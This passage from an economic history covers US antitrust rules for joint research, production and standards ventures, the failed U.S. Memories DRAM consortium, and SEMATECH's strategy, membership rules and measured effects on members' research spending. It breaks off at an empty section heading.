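Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the **rule of reason** and must count its effects on competition in research itself. This protection is automatic and also applies to cases under similar state laws. The sponsors described the Act as a clarification of existing law, which was largely true of this provision because courts were already likely to judge genuine joint research this way.

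**Actual damages.** A plaintiff who wins against a venture that has notified the government recovers the actual loss instead of triple damages, plus interest, normally from the date of the injury. The limit applies only to conduct within the scope of the notice, and only in lawsuits that begin after the notice takes effect. It does not protect a company already violating a court order against similar conduct. On the $200 million loss that the imaginary chipmaker Alder feared, five years' interest at 8%, compounded yearly, would add about $94 million, so Alder would pay less than half of the trebled award.

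To limit its liability to actual damages, a venture must tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who its members are and what it intends to do within 90 days of signing its agreement. One of the two agencies then publishes a short description in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally within 30 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential. The venture must report any change of membership within 90 days. Neither agency has to approve the venture or decide whether its plan is lawful before the protection begins.

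A plaintiff who wins can recover reasonable legal costs from the venture. A venture that wins can recover its legal costs if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. The second rule was meant for threats like Alioto's, and it applies even to ventures that have not notified the government.

**Excluded conduct.** Companies lose these protections when they go beyond joint research. The Act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. It also excludes agreements on the production or marketing of members' products, although a venture may license its own inventions. Agreements that force members to share inventions made elsewhere, or that stop them from doing other research, qualify only if the venture reasonably needs them to keep members from misusing its results or each other's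 secrets.

The Act would not have covered the carmakers' cross-licence or their common installation dates. That would not have made either practice illegal in itself, but a court would have judged them under ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages if the carmakers lost.

For an honest venture, the Act mainly reduces the cost of losing an antitrust case, though such a venture would probably win anyway. Registered ventures are still subject to antitrust law. The government can sue them, and a court can order them to stop. Competitors who fix prices during a research meeting can still go to prison.

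### U.S. Memories

The 1984 Act covered joint work only as far as prototypes, but by the late 1980s American computer makers were worried about a shortage of finished chips. Most American DRAM makers had left the business in the middle of the decade, and the American share of the world market had fallen in ten years from 60% to less than 20%. Japanese companies made nearly 80%. Then demand exceeded supply, and the price of chips that had cost $2 rose within two years to between $15 and $18, according to *High Price DRAMs* (1989). Hewlett-Packard shelved a portable computer because it could not get enough memory.

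In March 1989 Sanford Kane, a vice-president of IBM, told several American chipmakers that IBM would license its DRAM technology to a group of companies willing to build a new source of supply. According to the American Institute of Physics, Kane left IBM after 27 years to run the venture, which he announced in June. It planned to start making four-megabit chips, the newest generation, in 1991. Kane wanted it to supply up to 40% of American computer makers' needs by the mid-1990s.

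Tech Monitor names seven backers of U.S. Memories: the computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard, and the chipmakers Intel, Advanced Micro Devices, LSI Logic and National Semiconductor. The venture's chairman was Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic, who in 1977, as president of Fairchild, had called Japan's VLSI project an antitrust violation.

The original plan was to build three factories for $1 billion, half from the partners and half borrowed. When possible investors called it grandiose, Kane cut it to one factory and $350 million, with $150 million from the partners and the rest from Wall Street. In return, he required buyers to commit in advance to at least 75% of the output.

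About two dozen companies looked at the plan. Apple and Sun Microsystems refused without reading it, and Unisys also declined. On 10 January 1990 Kane met the seven backers and four undecided companies in a Dallas hotel. Corrigan put up a board with two empty columns, one for each company's investment and one for the chips it would buy. An hour later it was clear the group could not raise even $150 million. *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that, of the computer makers present, only IBM and Digital would promise to buy a significant share of their memory from the venture. Five days later Kane announced the end of U.S. Memories, having signed no investor beyond the original seven.

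### Why companies would not invest

By then the shortage had become a surplus, and prices were falling. A computer maker that had promised to buy a million chips a year at $10 each would pay $4 million a year more than a competitor with no such commitment if the market price fell to $6. If another shortage pushed the price to $16, it would save $6 million a year. Joining U.S. Memories was a way to insure against shortages, but it looked expensive when chips were plentiful.

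Computer makers could also hope to benefit without investing, because a new American factory would add to the world's supply and help hold down prices for every buyer. Chipmakers worried that a large cooperative would take business from the small companies responsible for much of the industry's innovation. Scott McNealy, Sun's chairman, thought the money would do more good in existing chip companies. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor called the venture "a lousy investment, a sucker's deal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990).

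Corrigan blamed Japanese chipmakers, who he said had pressured their American customers by announcing price cuts and plans for new factories. He conceded that he had no "smoking gun". A chipmaker with a surplus would have cut its prices anyway, so the announcements are weak evidence of pressure.

The surplus cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier plan had failed during the shortage. In 1988 a promoter named Lamond tried to launch a memory company with investors' cash and lease guarantees from chip users. The Los Angeles Times article *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails* reports that he found plenty of interest but no large industrial partner willing to sign. His start-up lacked famous backers and IBM's technology, which may have made it harder to sell. Still, companies that complained of high prices had already shown that they preferred to leave building the factory to others.

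Commercial objections explain the failure of U.S. Memories much better than antitrust law does. A joint factory lay outside the 1984 Act, so its owners had no statutory promise of the rule of reason and could have faced treble damages, but IBM and six other large companies had backed the plan despite this risk. The objections that Kane and his critics described concerned the price of chips, the size of the investment and the ability of a new company to make advanced products reliably. Limiting damages would not have made computer makers want more expensive chips. Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* observed that American chipmakers could not bring themselves to collaborate even with the government's blessing. Some companies' lawyers may have advised against joining for reasons that never reached the newspapers.

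### The extension to production in 1993

Congress was already considering bills to protect joint production when Kane announced his venture, and the campaign for them continued after it failed. Some would have gone well beyond the 1984 Act. One would have let the antitrust authorities certify a venture in advance, exempting it from all antitrust penalties and damages. Another would have created a safe harbour for ventures whose members had too little of the market to raise prices. In 1990 the House passed a simpler bill that extended the existing protections, but the Senate did not act. In the next Congress the Senate passed a bill, but the House adjourned without voting on it.

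Stockdale (1993), in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness*, argued that these bills were a mistake. He wrote that courts already judged production ventures under the rule of reason and that companies were forming more of them each year. He also thought joint production offered smaller benefits than joint research and carried greater risks. Research results can spill over to competitors, which can discourage firms from doing research, but finished chips do not spill over in this way. Partners in a factory must also agree on how much to make, and in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, cooperation on output led to the lowest production of the cases compared.

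That danger would have been limited for U.S. Memories, because Japanese companies controlled most of the market and could have undercut it. Stockdale did not think foreign competition would always provide that protection. The bills covered every industry, including those in which a few American companies faced no strong foreign rivals.

Both Judiciary Committees reported new bills in the spring of 1993, according to GovInfo's *Antitrust Policy*, and Congress passed the National Cooperative Production Amendments that June. The amendments guaranteed joint production the same rule-of-reason treatment as joint research. To limit its liability to actual damages, a production venture must notify the authorities and have its main production facilities in the United States. The companies that control its members must be American or come from countries whose antitrust law treats American companies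 in such ventures no worse than domestic ones. An earlier, stricter House bill would have excluded any venture that was more than 30% foreign-owned.

The amendments do not protect joint marketing or agreements to divide a market. Members may distribute the venture's products among themselves, as the backers of U.S. Memories had planned to do with most of its chips. But the Act protects members who combine existing factories only if the production involves a new product or technology.

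### The extension to standards bodies in 2004

Standards bodies write the technical specifications that let one company's products work with another's. Their committees bring competitors together, and a specification can shut a rival's product out of the market. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability against the non-profit American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers had misused one of its safety codes to damage a competitor's sales. The society was liable even though it had not approved their actions.

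The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies protections similar to those of research ventures. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the authorities can limit its liability to actual damages. To qualify, it must work by consensus and have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The law does not protect price fixing or market division.

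The 2004 law protects the standards body and its full-time staff but does not reduce the liability of participating companies. If engineers from two competing chipmakers rig a standard against a third, the standards body may owe only the actual loss, while the two chipmakers still face treble damages.

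## SEMATECH: purpose, members and departures

In 1987, the year three companies announced they were leaving MCC, American chipmakers formed SEMATECH (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology), a second consortium that also settled in Austin. SEMATECH had a narrower focus than MCC, borrowed many of its engineers from its members, and received about half its money from the Defense Department. But it abandoned its original plan within two years, largely because the members would not share the manufacturing processes on which they competed.

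### The case for a consortium

American companies that made chips for sale lost market share in the 1980s, falling from 57% of the world market in 1981 to 43% in 1986, and they lost about $2 billion in the slump of 1985-86. Mayer (1989) gives these figures in *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, a report for a federal advisory council. The companies designed good chips but were poor at making them. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese factories produced two to three times as many wafers as American ones in the same time, on the same equipment. They also got 98% of their wafers through production intact, compared with 80% to 90% in the United States.

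Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor, who had warned in 1978 that the industry might surrender to Japan, persuaded other companies to act together. Some early planners wanted the consortium to make DRAMs for sale. According to Reason's *DRAM Scam*, the remaining American DRAM makers did not want a new competitor, and IBM feared having to buy whatever chips the consortium could not sell elsewhere. The planners settled for research. (Brink Lindsey, who wrote the article, was a lawyer for foreign clients in trade cases and wanted Congress to end SEMATECH's funding.)

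The companies asked the government for help partly on defence grounds. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips, and recommended spending $200 million a year for five years on a manufacturing institute. Its panel included people from companies that became SEMATECH members. Congress authorised half that sum in December 1987, four months after the companies formed the consortium.

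SEMATECH had 14 members by 1988: Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of US chip-making capacity. They paid about $100 million a year and the Defense Department paid about the same. The state of Texas, its university and the city of Austin added incentives worth $68 million over the life of the programme.

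Clark McFadden, a lawyer who spoke at the same meeting as Moore, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, even if antitrust law had been no obstacle. He thought that public money made the project seem urgent and durable, and that most companies felt they could not risk being left out.

### Dues, borrowed engineers and foreign companies

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of its sales, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Companies that made chips for their own use paid on a similar basis. Every member had one vote on the board, which gave small companies more influence than their contributions alone would have.

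The members also lent employees to SEMATECH, usually for two years. *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports 219 borrowed employees in a workforce of 716. They made up nearly 60% of the technical staff, a far larger share than MCC had managed to borrow.

Mayer had wondered whether ambitious engineers would spend two years in Austin, away from the politics and opportunities of their own companies. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) suggests many would. Of the 19 engineers GAO interviewed after their return, almost all said they would go again, and 13 thought the experience valuable for their careers. Technical executives at the member companies rated the staff on loan highly, although they were judging people their own companies had sent. GAO credited senior executives' interest in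 SEMATECH with encouraging employees to apply.

SEMATECH admitted only companies based in the United States and owned mainly by Americans. In 1988 it turned away NEC, which had an American factory, and Hitachi's American subsidiary. A poster at its Austin headquarters read "Loose Lips Sink Chips". But members could still work with foreign companies elsewhere, and at least five of the 14 already had joint arrangements with Japanese companies, through which knowledge could reach Japan.

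SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. Its by-laws also prohibited members from using the consortium to discuss the development, marketing or pricing of their own products, the subjects most likely to lead to collusion.

### Why the members stopped trying to share processes

Under the first plan, SEMATECH would build a factory, use it to develop better ways of making chips, and teach them to its members. It would begin with circuit lines 0.8 micrometres wide and reach 0.35 by 1993, six to twelve months before the leading foreign companies were expected to. Builders finished the factory in less than half the usual time, working two ten-hour shifts a day, seven days a week. The factory, a utility building and office renovations cost $177 million in total.

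IBM contributed its process for making a four-megabit DRAM, and AT&T contributed its process for SRAM, a faster kind of memory chip. Both companies made chips mainly for their own equipment, which may explain why they were willing to share. Most other members competed with one another to sell chips. A company's process determined how many good chips it got from each wafer, and therefore what each chip cost. Ham and colleagues say the plan changed mainly because members would not share processes so important to their success.

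The members had also joined for different reasons. Moore recalled that some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. They also learned less from the factory than they had hoped. Engineers improve a process by making chips in large numbers and tracing the defects, but SEMATECH planned to process hundreds of wafers a day while IBM's plant was processing thousands. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor, who also attacked U.S. Memories, had called it preposterous to try to learn manufacturing without manufacturing. Moore, a supporter of SEMATECH, later agreed that little could be learned without running at full volume.

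A study in early 1989 found that SEMATECH's members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. SEMATECH concluded that American equipment makers would not survive such a loss of business without a major effort to help them. The members decided to put more of their money into better equipment from these shared suppliers, and less into processes of their own.

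This was a move from horizontal to vertical cooperation. Rival chipmakers can both want a more reliable etching machine without telling each other how they will use it. Yasuo Tarui had chosen lithography and silicon crystals for the VLSI project's joint laboratory for a similar reason. Working together also spared suppliers from conflicting demands. Several chipmakers had asked the Silicon Valley Group to modify a machine that coats wafers with light-sensitive material, and the company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, the top ten made up the standard version, and development took nine months less.

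SEMATECH's budget shows how far its work shifted. In this table, the shares in the first row come from GAO, and the spending figures in the last two rows come from *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

| Spending | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget for research outside SEMATECH | Under 20% (1987 plan) | 48% (1991) |
| Projects with equipment makers | Under $30 million (1989) | About $130 million (1991) |
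| Equipment for experiments on SEMATECH's own lines | $119 million (1989) | $45 million (1990) |

The change may have been less sudden than it appears in the second row, because SEMATECH's 1989 plan already committed $104 million to outside research. However, that figure included money for universities and national laboratories, and some of it may not have been paid until later years.

SEMATECH spent the most on lithography, $145 million between 1988 and 1992, mostly on work with two suppliers. One was GCA, which had dominated the market for steppers before Nikon and Canon entered it. SEMATECH typically shared the cost of developing a machine with the supplier, and some members then tested it on their own production lines.

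The late change of plan was expensive. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. At the end of 1991 it had surplus equipment that had cost $55.2 million, partly because it had moved to larger wafers and partly because it had cut back its plans to make DRAMs. It bought one memory tester for $500,000 in 1989 and sold it two years later for $105,000. GAO thought that if SEMATECH had studied the suppliers carefully at the start, it would have put money into them sooner and perhaps built a cheaper factory.

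### Noyce, trust and the industry roadmap

SEMATECH had no permanent chief executive until Robert Noyce took the job in July 1988. Noyce had co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Intel with Moore, so few others had his standing among chipmakers. He and his deputy, Paul Castrucci, cut the planned staff from 750 to 650, dropped plans for a second factory and moved more money into outside research. Noyce led the consortium until he died in 1990.

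SEMATECH's leaders said members' commitment grew "from casual to urgent" during 1988. Noyce gave much of the credit to the government's decision to take part, which convinced companies that the consortium would last. His staff also credited daily contact between people from different companies. They were describing their own work after only a year, but later evidence supports them. Members told GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Moore recalled that once companies learned this, they duplicated less of each other's research and followed fewer false leads.

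Moore also said that antitrust concerns had kept chipmakers from talking openly, except at certain conferences, until legislation made such conversations possible. His account supports the 1984 law better than what MCC's founders told Congress, because it describes a change in how companies behaved. But it is one executive's recollection, and the new building and $100 million a year of public money may also have encouraged the companies to talk.

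Equipment suppliers also needed reassurance, because bringing their newest machines to Austin risked showing them to competitors. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them own the resulting inventions. About 140 suppliers formed their own association, SEMI/SEMATECH, which had a seat on the consortium's board.

SEMATECH's roadmaps came out of workshops it held in 1987 and 1988, where it asked engineers from companies, universities and government which advances each stage of its plan would require. The roadmaps set out the equipment, materials and processes needed in each main production area. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, later drew up roadmaps for the whole industry, and SEMATECH took a leading part in pursuing them.

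A roadmap is useful because a chipmaker needs many new tools at once. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use without coatings, etching tools and measuring instruments that work at the same scale. If suppliers aim for different dates, those that finish early must wait for the rest. A common timetable helps each supplier decide when to invest.

The roadmap gave competitors common dates, as the carmakers' agreement on exhaust controls had. But companies were free to beat the roadmap's targets, whereas the carmakers had agreed not to fit devices before a set date. In the late 1990s, circuit lines shrank faster than the industry had expected. Ham and colleagues see a different danger, that a wrong forecast hurts everyone at once when a whole industry plans around it.

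### The rules against free riding

SEMATECH's members paid fixed dues into a shared budget. They had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a company could not learn what it wanted and stop paying the next month. A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since SEMATECH began, which discouraged companies from waiting to see whether the research succeeded.

A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year. SEMATECH licensed its own inventions only to members for two years. After that, other American companies could use them for a small royalty.

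Cypress encountered the first of these rules in 1989. Its engineers visited Westech, which made wafer-polishing machines, and noticed one in a back room that they were not allowed to see. Westech's managers gave Rodgers evasive answers. He learned the reason the next year as an expert witness in a tax dispute, in which SEMATECH claimed to be a charitable organisation exempt from local taxes. The court papers included a contract that required Westech to withhold the machine from non-members for a year. A SEMATECH spokesman defended such terms, saying that members who had paid for new technology should have the first chance to use it.

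How much did exclusivity matter to the members? Irwin and Klenow offer a formula that helps to answer this. They measure the research that a company can effectively use as

R + (1 + s) u C

where R is the company's own research, C is the total that all members pay in, and s is the government's contribution for each dollar from members. The last term, u, is how useful a dollar of shared research is to that company, compared with a dollar of its own.

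Suppose Alder, the imaginary chipmaker, pays dues of $5 million. The members together pay $100 million and the government matches it, so the shared research costs $200 million. Alder breaks even if each dollar of research is worth 2.5 cents to it, half the 5 cents it would need without the government's money. A member could therefore gain from SEMATECH even if most of the research was of no use to it.

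If each dollar of research is worth 5 cents to Alder, Alder gets $10 million of value for the $5 million it pays. But suppose it could leave and still get $6 million of that value by buying the same machines a few months later. Membership would then add only $4 million, so Alder would do better outside, even though the research was as good as before.

### Why exclusivity ended

The holdback rule harmed the suppliers that SEMATECH was trying to save. A new generation of memory chips appeared about every two and a half years, so a supplier that waited a year to sell its newest machine to companies outside the consortium could miss two-fifths of the period when those buyers most wanted it. Japan bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, so an American supplier that could not sell there would struggle to pay for its next machine. Its Japanese competitors faced no such limit.

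SEMATECH gave up the holdback in 1991. Suppliers could then sell a machine anywhere as soon as it was ready for the market, but members kept the right to order and receive it first. Irwin and Klenow put this head start at six to nine months. SEMATECH later also abandoned its exclusive licences.

Members therefore had less reason to pay. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless it gave members specific advantages. Rockwell saw a paradox in American chipmakers needing strong suppliers, because those suppliers would sell the same machines to Japanese chipmakers, who were better at using them.

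Members still voted on which machines to develop, learned about them early, and could compare problems with other chipmakers. Some also received equipment. Intel got an etching machine worth $1.5 million, $700,000 towards its installation and $1.2 million for testing it, together worth about 23% of its yearly dues. Rodgers called such deals kickbacks. Testing a machine in full production takes time and reduces a company's output, and SEMATECH needed the data, but chipmakers outside the consortium could not do the same work on the same terms.

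There is little sign that, by 1992, outside chipmakers were benefiting much from SEMATECH's work without contributing to it. GAO interviewed executives at ten American chipmakers that had not joined, and they generally reported slight benefits at most. But many of the improved machines were only then coming onto the market, so the interviews may have been too early to show how much outsiders would gain.

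### Who left, and who never joined

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had shifted from developing better processes to funding equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic had told GAO that they were not getting the returns they had expected. They had joined to learn how to raise yields and cut costs in their existing factories, and were less interested in the next generation of equipment.

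In terms of Irwin and Klenow's formula, the change of plan had made the research less useful to these companies. The first two also left only weeks after the end of SEMATECH's holdback had made membership less valuable to everyone. None of the three gave this as its reason, and their complaint about the research is specific enough to believe. Vertical cooperation made it easier for most members to work together, but it led those that had wanted help with manufacturing itself to leave.

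AT&T reportedly gave notice in 1994 that it might leave in two years. It stayed, and its chip business, renamed Lucent, was still a member in 1998. The notice gave a dissatisfied AT&T the option to leave and let it put pressure on the other members without giving up its place.

Smaller chipmakers objected to the cost of joining. Most of the ten nonmembers that GAO questioned said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum dues of $1 million. Cypress added that it could not spare its best engineers for a year or more. According to MIT Technology Review (2011), Rodgers called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" of large companies that was slow to share technology with small ones.

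GAO was unsure that lower dues would attract small companies, and four of the ten executives said that information about the research, or access to seminars and papers, would help them most. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership, much like the one MCC already had. Many small companies also competed by designing specialised chips, and some had other companies make them, so research on manufacturing equipment was less useful to them. According to Moore, one of SEMATECH's disappointments was that essentially no new American company ever joined, although the number of chip companies had grown rapidly.

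### The end of federal money

Congress had planned to fund SEMATECH for five years but continued for four more. In 1992 the Defense Department's research agency wanted to stop reserving money for the consortium. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or implied that they would not pay more to replace that money. Texas Instruments and AT&T said that any increase in their payments would have to come out of their own research budgets.

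Two years later SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal grant. Moore recalled that this surprised people in Washington, where programmes "seem to have a life of their own". The decision was only partly voluntary. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an understanding that the money would stop after ten years, and Congress was growing sceptical of aid to particular industries. The grants ended in 1996, having totalled about $850 million.

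The members then kept SEMATECH going without a subsidy, which most of them had said in 1992 they would not do. Its budget fell from $200 million a year to $160 million in 1997, but companies now paid all of it, up from about $100 million before. New foreign partners supplied some of the money, but not most of it. American chipmakers were doing much better by then, so they could more easily afford the dues. Even so, their willingness to pay without a subsidy is good evidence that they valued membership.

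### Larger wafers and foreign members

The foreign companies joined to help with the move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300, which no chipmaker wanted to lead. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area and so yields many more chips, but almost every machine in the factory must change to handle it. Developing the new machines would cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size.

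Intel had led the industry's move to 150-millimetre wafers and IBM the move to 200. Each had bought test wafers, subsidised suppliers and promised to buy the new machines. Intel then took two years longer than planned to reach full production, and both companies concluded that leading had cost more than it was worth. Their competitors could wait and buy machines that already worked. The industry responded to this spillover problem by sharing the cost of the next move.

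In late 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative with 13 chipmakers, of which six were American, three European, three South Korean and one Taiwanese. Each paid about $2 million for the first 18 months. Ten Japanese companies formed their own consortium, Selete, a few months later. The two groups agreed on common standards before anyone built a 300-millimetre factory. Suppliers had produced ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers, but chipmakers would accept only two for 300-millimetre wafers.

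The initiative tested machines but did not pay to develop them, so suppliers carried most of the risk. Acting together protected the chipmakers well, but largely at their suppliers' expense. The chip market slumped in 1997, and finer circuit lines were yielding more chips from each 200-millimetre wafer, so chipmakers had less need for larger wafers. They had expected seven trial lines to be running in 1998 but had none, and they postponed mass production from 2000 to 2002. Suppliers that had met the original timetable had spent $25 million or more on each machine and had few sales in prospect, which left them worse off than those that had ignored it.

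Some of SEMATECH's former supporters in Washington objected that foreign companies might now receive knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for. SEMATECH required the newcomers to get written permission before using unpublished data from the federal years, and did not guarantee them licences to its patents. In 1998 it created International SEMATECH for its growing number of projects with foreign companies, and a year later the whole consortium reorganised under that name. According to Flamm and Wang, it then had eight American and five foreign members.

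The consortium later moved from Austin to Albany, New York, with support from the state. The State University of New York Polytechnic Institute absorbed it in 2015.

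## SEMATECH: what it achieved

SEMATECH's members kept paying for it after the federal grants ended, which Flamm and Wang consider the only certain evidence that they valued it. It is harder to say how much research SEMATECH saved or stimulated, or whether it revived the American chip industry.

### How much research the members saved

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies. They had data on 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, or 689 company-years. Only six of the 14 founding members were among them: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The sample left out IBM, AT&T and other members whose main business was not chips.

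The members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. Some of the other companies' increase may have come from new companies, which often spend heavily on research before they sell much. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own record, controlling for its age, its research spending the year before, and industry-wide changes in each year.

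According to published estimates, SEMATECH membership reduced a company's research spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales, with 1.4% taken as typical. In 1991, the six members studied sold $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, including their dues. At the typical rate, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH, so they saved roughly $300 million a year. This figure excludes the other eight members and assumes that SEMATECH changed neither the members' sales nor other companies' research.

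The margin of error is wide. One of the main estimates, a cut of 1.3% of sales, has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, so the true cut could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3% of sales, or about $70 million to $470 million for the six companies in 1991.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets, and five replied. Three said their total spending was unchanged, so their dues had come out of their own research. The other two said they had spent less because their research had become more efficient.

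### Why lower spending can mean success

Irwin and Klenow's formula, R + (1 + s) u C, adds to a company's own research, R, the members' total dues, C, increased by the government's contribution, s, and weighted by their usefulness to the company, u. Suppose there are 14 equal members, each paying 1% of its sales. Their total dues equal 14% of one company's sales, and the government matches them. If u is 0.1, the shared research is worth

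(1 + 1) × 0.1 × 14% = 2.8% of sales

to each member. A company with sales of $1 billion and a research budget of $100 million can cut its own research to $72 million and lose no knowledge, because the shared research is worth another $28 million to it. It also pays $10 million in dues, so its total spending falls to $82 million, a saving of 1.8% of sales.

The same sum can be run backwards. A total saving of 1.4% of sales implies that a dollar of shared research was worth nearly nine cents to each member. Fourteen companies could use the same result, so together they could replace about $1.20 of private research with each shared dollar. Much of the members' saving in this example is simply the government's money. They spend 1.4% of sales less, but the government spends an amount equal to 1% of their sales, which leaves the country a saving of only 0.4%. (SEMATECH's actual dues were capped,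 so the federal grant was smaller relative to the largest members' sales.)

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of why companies joined SEMATECH. If members had joined to commit themselves to research that benefits everyone, their research spending should have risen, by at most 1% of sales. If they had joined to stop duplicating each other's work, it should have fallen. The evidence favoured the second explanation, which weakened the case for subsidising SEMATECH, because companies that save money by sharing research have good reason to do it without a subsidy.

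The study's other results are less informative. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to other companies, or by 2 to 5% of assets. A research saving of 1.4% of sales could explain only about a quarter of the first figure, so something else was probably helping the members. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment in factories and equipment. Their estimates of the effect on annual productivity growth ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.8. The standard errors were about four to five points, so they could not tell whether SEMATECH made its members more productive.

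### When shared research creates more research

Flamm and Wang re-examined the data and found several problems. Only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, and all six members were in that group. Twelve others either made no semiconductors or only supplied materials to companies that did. The results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were also swapped in the published table. One estimate was printed as a cut of 1.04% but should have been about 0.01%.

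Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The table gives some of their estimates, the first three from the original data and the rest from the larger sample.

| Companies and period | Method | Change in members' research, % of sales | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71, to 1993 | All companies count equally | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Original 71, to 1993 | Larger companies count more | −1.53 | 0.52 |
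| Makers of integrated circuits, to 1993 | Larger companies count more | −1.52 | 0.55 |
| Makers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | Larger companies count more | −2.25 | 0.69 |
| Makers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | All companies count equally | −3.96 | 5.04 |
| Makers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | Year-to-year changes, larger companies count more | −0.71 | 1.23 |

The estimates in the table are all negative, but only three are clearly different from zero. Doubling the number of years under SEMATECH made the results less precise, which suggests that its effect varied over time. The gap was widest in 1998, when other chipmakers sharply increased their research. Flamm and Wang speculate that members had less need to catch up because of their earlier joint work. They also found slightly higher research spending among equipment suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH, but this result could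 easily be due to chance.

Their more important objection is about what a fall in spending means. Irwin and Klenow's formula treats shared research as a substitute for private research, but the two may be complements, with shared research making a company's own projects more worthwhile. The imaginary chipmakers Alder and Birch, for example, could afford to design their new chips only after splitting the cost of the preliminary work.

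Both effects can occur in the same company. Suppose SEMATECH saves Alder $20 million of equipment tests, and the better equipment makes a new $15 million chip project worth starting. Alder's research spending falls by $5 million. Someone who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the consortium had eliminated $5 million of duplicated work and led to no new research.

A fall in members' spending therefore shows only that any savings were larger than any new research, not that the subsidy was wasted. Flamm and Wang add that cheaper research raises profits, which may attract new companies that also do research. They conclude, with reservations about their estimates, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but $300 million a year is far too precise an estimate.

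### Returns, share prices and audits

In 1996, Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993, and judged the consortium favourably. But their sample left out unfinished projects, which probably biased it towards quick successes. About 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

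The members' return also differs from the country's. If members pay $100 million, the government adds $100 million, and the research is worth $150 million to the members, they have made 50% on their money. The country has lost $50 million unless other companies or customers gained at least that much. The same problem affects a much later claim by a SEMATECH strategist, reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, that members were earning 540% a year. He made the claim while recommending the consortium's methods to other industries.

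John Horrigan (1996), in a doctoral dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Shares rose strongly for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. There was some sign that companies outside SEMATECH also gained. This pattern makes sense if competition forces chipmakers to pass their savings on to customers. But it is hard to believe that one technical announcement could noticeably change the value of a company as large as IBM, so some of the effect may be coincidence.

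GAO, Congress's auditor, relied mostly on what the participants told it. For its report *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), 13 of the 14 original members answered questions about the return on their investment. Six said they were at least breaking even, and two more, AT&T and Texas Instruments, said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed, and the other three gave no overall answer.

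Some companies reported specific benefits. NCR said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. By SEMATECH's cost model, improvements to a machine that deposits tungsten on wafers saved more than $2 million a year for each machine in full use. According to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while putting about $17 million a year into SEMATECH. A study of research budgets would miss these factory savings. But the estimates come from the companies and their consortium, and the companies wanted the federal grants to continue.

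SEMATECH set out to make chips with lines 0.35 micrometres wide, using only American equipment, by the end of 1992, and did so in January 1993. But its members told GAO that this would bring American equipment level with Japan's, not back into the lead as originally intended. GAO later concluded that SEMATECH had promised more than it could do in five years on $200 million a year.

### Did SEMATECH revive the American chip industry?

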